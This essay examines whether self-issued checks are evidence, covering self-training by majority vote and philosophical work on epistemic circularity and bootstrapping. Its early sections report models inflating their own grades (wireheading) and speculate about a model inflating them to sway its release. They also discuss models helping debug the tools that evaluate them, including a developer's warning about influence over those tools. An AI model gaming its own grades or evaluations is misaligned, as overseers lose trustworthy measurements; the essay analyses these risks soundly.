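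In their own training runs, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult test problems and became right on 13 of them, although the model had not trained on these problems. He and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model on six problems and mostly rewarded wrong answers. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

Labels still helped more than voting. After 20 steps, voting had raised the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 problems from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for training on right answers. The runs were much shorter than those that collapsed, and errors from successive steps were already adding up slightly faster than expected by chance. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception or where the model sees the same questions repeatedly.

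He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as running a program against tests or checking a proof in Lean. These rewards also rely on answers being easier to check than to produce, but the checker doesn't change when the model does. The model can still learn to exploit faults in the checker.

### When the model writes its own grade

With voting, a model earns a high reward only if its answers agree. If the reward is a grade the model writes itself, it can earn more just by writing a higher number. Damani and colleagues prevent this with a Brier penalty, which compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer matches a reference answer.

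*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested whether two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learn to inflate their own grades on three tasks. *Wireheading* means gaining reward by interfering with how it is measured instead of doing the task. When the grade determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades with no matching gain in accuracy. The effect was strongest for summarisation, where there is no single right answer to contradict a generous grade.

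Most of the inflation disappeared when the models still graded themselves but the grades didn't affect the reward, though some overconfidence remained. The paper adds that this separation might not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could have other reasons to give itself high grades, such as influencing whether its developer releases it. The experiments did not test that possibility.

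Another safeguard is to reward each answer according to how its grade compares with the grades of other answers to the same question. Inflating every grade by the same amount then has no effect on training. But a model can still learn to write answers that its own grading overrates, such as long or confident ones.

### Developers whose models help measure those models

Companies now use their models to help evaluate those same models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", a level that still involves human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

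A rater that credits Claude with work it didn't lead could inflate such a figure. Suppose Claude led 20 per cent of the work, and the rater recognised 95 per cent of this but wrongly counted 8 per cent of the rest. The index would be 19 + 6.4, or about 25 per cent. But a rater with that false-positive rate would have reported at least 8 per cent in February, when the published figure was under 1 per cent. So if the rater and the kind of work stayed the same, false positives can't explain much of the rise.

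That condition may not hold, because a newer rater might apply the definition more generously, and newer models might describe their work in a way that makes their part look larger. People could test for both by rating a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings. Outsiders would be better for this, since the company's employees also have an interest in the result.

Developers also use models to work on the tools that test them. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that because of time pressure, its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. The same month, OpenAI wrote that its Codex team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and diagnose test results.

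This kind of help can affect a grade even though the model isn't assigning one. If a test fails because of a bug, the model may propose a repair that makes the test easier. Anthropic warns in its card that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could influence the tools that measure its capabilities, and that teams under pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6.

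The card also describes a check that didn't rely on the model's own work. Because the model had reached the top of most automated tests of research ability, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether it could replace a junior researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. None thought so. Their answers came from working with the model, so a faulty test program could not have altered them, but 16 people from one company are a small and not very independent sample.

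## Whether a self-issued certificate is evidence

The 16 employees who assessed Claude Opus 4.6 gave Anthropic a check that a faulty test program could not distort, but anyone who relies on that check has to trust the employees' judgement. The regress thesis, that every certification ends in something that certifies itself, generalises this point:

1. Some system issues every certificate, and some system reads it.
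2. Nobody should rely on a system without grounds for thinking it reliable.
3. Those grounds are another certificate.

If all three premises are true, the chain of certificates must go on forever, return to a system already in it, or stop at a system that has no certificate. Stopping would violate the second premise. If an endless chain is also impossible, the chain must be circular.

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives two reasons to disregard the endless chain. Nobody can complete a demonstration with infinitely many steps. People also have only a few basic sources of belief, such as perception, memory and reasoning, so a chain of reasons soon returns to a source it has already used. A chain of machines soon repeats itself too, since there are only so many compilers, provers and processors.

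The first premise is true if "system" includes people, such as a mathematician who checks a proof on paper. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Whether trust needs a certificate first

A person can have grounds for relying on a machine without having a certificate. Alston distinguishes between being justified in a belief and justifying it by argument. A person may have good reason to think a colleague is angry, because of how he looks and talks, without being able to say what the signs are. Similarly, someone who has read and understood Davis's basic proof checker may have grounds for relying on it that they never write down.

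A defender of the regress will reply that this reader relies on eyesight and reasoning, which need grounds as well. The argument then depends on the second premise, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a source must in fact be reliable and the user must have no particular reason to doubt it, which starts no regress. On the strong reading, the user must first know that the source is reliable. The philosopher Stewart Cohen discusses a similar requirement, the *KR principle*, which holds that a source can give people knowledge only if they know that it is reliable. His wording allows either kind of knowledge to come first, but the regress requires the knowledge of reliability to come first.

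*Internalism*, a general view held by some philosophers, makes the strong reading attractive. Bergmann's *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* describes it as the view that a belief is justified only if the person is aware of what supports it. *Externalists* reject this requirement. *Reliabilists*, for instance, think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the person knows the process is reliable.

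Alston argues against the strong reading by applying it repeatedly. Suppose that seeing a tree in good light justifies the belief that a tree is there only if the person is also justified in believing that sight in good light is reliable. The sight of the tree and the justified belief about sight together form a new condition. By the same reasoning, this condition is enough only if the person is justified in believing that it too leads to true beliefs, and so on. The demand has to stop somewhere, and Alston asks, "if at some point, why not at the outset?"

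This is a good argument against applying the demand to every source, but it doesn't show which sources are exempt. People can't check their eyesight without using their senses, but they can easily check a fuel gauge with a dipstick, so it seems reasonable to apply the demand to the gauge.

The strong reading also proves too much. The Pyrrhonians, who were ancient sceptics, combined it with the claim that people can learn that a source is reliable only by first knowing that some of the beliefs it produces are true. Together these claims make knowledge impossible, because each kind of knowledge has to come before the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls this the *problem of the criterion*. Someone who uses the strong reading against compilers must therefore accept that nobody has even everyday knowledge, and the argument gives no reason to think self-certification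 worse than perception. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that requiring prior knowledge of reliability over-intellectualises knowledge.

Other philosophers accept the strong reading and look for a starting point that needs no evidence. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid held that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable, but then our trust in common sense rests on common sense itself. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to presuppose that perception is reliable, because without such presuppositions they couldn't investigate anything. Duncan Pritchard replies that this seems to show only that the presupposition is practical. An engineer likewise has to run the first test on some processor, but having to use it is no evidence that it works.

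### Using a source to support itself

An argument is *epistemically circular*, in Alston's sense, if it uses premises that come from a source to support the claim that the source is reliable. His example is an argument from the track record of sense perception. One person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a second person looks and confirms it. After many checks, they find that 97 per cent of the beliefs were true and conclude that perception is reliable. But every check used perception, and a camera wouldn't help because somebody would have to look at the photographs.

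This differs from *logical circularity*, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The premises here are only about goldfinches and other things people saw. The reliability of perception is not among them, but people assume it in practice when they accept what they see.

Alston concludes that the argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify the belief that it is there, the premises are justified before anyone considers whether perception is reliable, and can then justify the conclusion. On this account, a person making the argument assumes in practice that perception is reliable, but need not already have grounds for that assumption.

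The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they would reject its premises. No one can complete what Alston calls *full reflective justification* either, which requires showing that every premise is justified, then every premise used to show that, and so on. He compares this to tying something down with a rope, then tying down that rope with another. We can make any particular belief as secure as we like, but there will always be some premise we haven't shown to be justified.

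Alston later became less satisfied with circular arguments. He pointed out that users of a crystal ball can also say that if the ball is reliable, its own track record can show that it is. Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, raises a related objection, that epistemic circularity prevents people from telling reliable practices from unreliable ones. This is a serious limitation for anyone choosing between two compilers that are each certified only by themselves.

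### The driver who trusts her fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel published an example that makes the problem harder to dismiss. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out step by step. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, though in fact it is. One day she looks at it and reasons:

- The gauge reads "full".
- The tank is full.
- So this time the gauge matches the tank.

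She does this on many days, with various readings, and records a match every time. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

She has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have recorded 30 matches out of 30 even if it had been stuck at "full" for a month. Yet according to reliabilism, every step seems to be in order. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable, so she is justified in believing the tank is full. The third line follows from the first two, and the general conclusion follows by ordinary induction from many cases.

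Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*. Titelbaum shows that the problem doesn't depend on induction. If Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can "establish" that it is reliable with a single reading.

After a month of readings, Roxanne still doesn't know whether the gauge is reliable. Alston's point about persuasion doesn't explain what has gone wrong, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

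### Checks that cannot fail

Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne could not have reached any other result. He calls an inquiry into a claim a *no-lose investigation* if three things are true at the start:

- The person isn't yet justified in believing the claim.
- The person knows that the inquiry will not justify believing the opposite.
- The person knows that if the claim is true, the inquiry will justify believing it.

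He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The jester talks all evening, and all his stories are true. The king has still learned nothing, because he would have heard similar stories either way.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because a person who checks whether they are conscious can't get the answer no, yet still knows that they are conscious. Titelbaum replies that such a person was already justified in believing it before the check, so the first condition isn't met.

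Probability theory leads to a similar result. Roxanne's probability that the gauge is accurate, before she looks, must equal the average of her probabilities afterwards:

P(accurate) = P(match) × P(accurate | match) + P(mismatch) × P(accurate | mismatch).

Her procedure makes a mismatch impossible, so P(match) is 1 and P(mismatch) is 0. The equation then reduces to P(accurate) = P(accurate | match), which means a match doesn't change the probability that the gauge is accurate. The likelihood ratio is 1 because accurate and faulty gauges are both certain to pass.

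Unlike Roxanne, a real driver would know that something was wrong if the gauge still read "full" after 300 miles without a refill. She would still be judging the gauge by its own readings, but some readings would now count against it. Titelbaum excludes this possibility by supposing that Roxanne's brother may drive the car or partly fill the tank before each reading, so that no pattern in the readings can reveal a fault.

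Alvin Goldman made a related point about eyesight. If it erred at random, people would see a chair in one place and then in another, and would notice the contradictions. If it erred consistently, they might never notice. The value of a circular check therefore depends on whether the fault is random or consistent. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* similarly argues that believing a witness merely because he says he is reliable is dogmatic, but judging him critically by a rich body of his testimony can be reasonable. One likely reason is that a witness who says more has more chances to contradict himself.

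### Easy knowledge

Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends well beyond reliabilism. Any theory that rejects the KR principle lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. They can then use that knowledge to certify the source, which seems too easy. He called this the *problem of easy knowledge*.

One example doesn't depend on a track record. A visitor sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, it isn't a white table under a red lamp, so the visitor seems to have ruled out that possibility just by looking at the table.

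Some invented numbers show why this is wrong. Before looking, the visitor gives a probability of 0.10 to a red table in ordinary light, 0.01 to a white table under a red lamp, and 0.89 to cases in which the table would not look red. The table looks red, which leaves only the first two possibilities. The probability of a red table rises to 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91, but the probability of a white table under a red lamp also rises, from 0.01 to about 0.09, so the visitor is now less sure that there is no trick. Any good reason to rule out the lamp must come from elsewhere, such as knowing that red lamps are rare.

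When a system passes its own check, it becomes slightly more likely that the system contains an attack designed to pass that check, because the pass rules out some of the other possibilities.

Philosophers still disagree about what follows from easy knowledge. Jackson's *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* criticises Cohen's presentation and offers what Jackson considers a stronger version of the argument. McBride's *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017) looks for a solution that still allows experience to justify beliefs immediately. Titelbaum argues, without a full proof, that people who reject scepticism can exclude no-lose investigations only by giving up either externalism or the rule that justified beliefs also justify whatever follows from them.

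### Benign and malignant circles

A reliabilist can accept that Roxanne knows her conclusion and say that our discomfort is about something else. If the source is reliable, its outputs are knowledge, and reasoning from them can transmit that knowledge to a conclusion about the source itself. The same reasoning transmits no knowledge if the source is unreliable, and the person reasoning may be unable to tell which case they are in.

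Michael Bergmann defends a version of this reply by distinguishing *malignant* from *benign* circles. A circle is malignant if the person doubts the source, or ought to, because the doubt undermines every premise that comes from it. If a mechanic tells Roxanne that her model of gauge often sticks, another month of readings from it can't restore her confidence. If the person neither doubts the source nor has reason to, the circle is benign, as when people trust their memory partly because they remember it being right.

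The distinction explains why some circular arguments seem harmless, but it doesn't settle Roxanne's case. She has no doubts, and it isn't obvious that she should have any, but most people still think she has learned nothing.

For machines, the distinction between benign and malignant circles supports the critics' view, because people usually ask for a certificate when they already have some doubt. Coq's users know that somebody finds a critical bug about once a year, and readers of Thompson's lecture know that a compiler can hide a backdoor. If such a doubt is serious enough to undermine trust, the circle is malignant, and the system's own certificate can't remove the doubt. A slight doubt may leave the circle benign, but then there is less need for a certificate.

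A system's reports about itself may deserve no special suspicion. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with some qualifications, that using a doubtful source to judge its own reliability is no worse than using it to judge anything else. The question would then be whether to trust the source on any subject. This argument fits proof checkers quite well. A prover that might accept an invalid proof about itself might also accept one about prime numbers, so users who trust it on prime numbers need a specific reason to distrust it on its own code. One such reason would be that an attacker had exploited a bug to fake the self-proof.

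### Methods that recommend themselves

Self-endorsement is weak evidence, but the philosopher David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) shows why we can't ignore it altogether. An inductive method turns evidence into expectations, such as an estimate of the share of red balls in an urn after seven of the first ten drawn were red. It can also estimate how accurate various methods will be, including itself. Lewis called a method *immodest* if it estimates that it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals.

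Suppose a method isn't immodest and rates some rival as more accurate than itself. Someone who wants accurate estimates and fully trusts the method should switch to the rival, because they can't coherently trust that rating and keep using the original method. Lewis compared such a method to a consumer magazine that advises its readers to buy a different one.

A method we fully trust must therefore rate itself at least as accurate as any alternative, but a bad method can do the same. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.99 from the same evidence, each will expect its own forecast to get the better Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

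| Forecast | Expected penalty if the probability is 0.7 | Expected penalty if it is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster calculates with the middle column, where 0.7 scores better, and the second with the last column, where 0.99 scores better. Under this score, every forecaster's own forecast comes out best by its own calculation, so that result is no evidence of accuracy. But the result depends on the score. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 1 would score better than 0.7 by the first forecaster's own calculation.

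Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) describes a more extreme case. He imagines minds that expect that whatever has happened often will stop happening. Their method keeps failing, and when somebody asks why they still use it, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own standard is a strong reason to expect it to work next time.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can judge their own reasoning without using it, so the best anyone can do is examine it with all the intelligence they have and correct what they find. He thinks this differs from a simple circular argument, in which A supports B and B supports A, although he concedes that someone making a circular argument could claim to be doing the same thing. One real difference is that an honest examination can find the reasoning faulty. People discovered optical illusions using their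 own senses, for example when a stick that looked bent in water felt straight. The minds Yudkowsky imagines cannot discover their mistakes this way, because they count every failure of their method as evidence for it.

### Failing and passing

Suppose a system gives an answer and then marks it as wrong. At least one of these outputs must be mistaken, since if the answer is right, the verdict is wrong. We can conclude this without trusting the system. If the system instead marks its answer as right, both outputs may be correct or both may be mistaken.

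The same asymmetry appears in probabilities when sound systems almost always pass. Suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of being sound. Suppose also that a sound system fails its self-check one time in 1,000, perhaps because of a harmless accident in the set-up, and a faulty one fails one time in five.

| Result | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty | Probability of soundness afterwards |
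|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Fail | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

A faulty system is 200 times as likely to fail the check as a sound one, so a failure changes our opinion almost completely. A pass is weaker evidence, because a sound system is only about 1.25 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. It would be strong evidence if the check caught nearly every fault.

A system's failure to certify itself counts against it only if a sound system would probably have succeeded. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of ordinary strength cannot prove its own consistency. Failing to produce such a proof is therefore no sign of a fault, and a theory of this kind that does produce one is inconsistent.

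If a deterministic compiler fails a bootstrap test, something in the compilers or the build is wrong, but passing is no evidence against an error that reproduces itself exactly. If a prover rejects the proof of its own correctness, the prover or the proof needs repair. Acceptance is good evidence against accidental bugs, but not against a bug that somebody exploited. A model that gives two contradictory answers a confidence of 0.9 each has overrated at least one of them. Even if a model's scores never conflict, it may only be repeating the same misconception.
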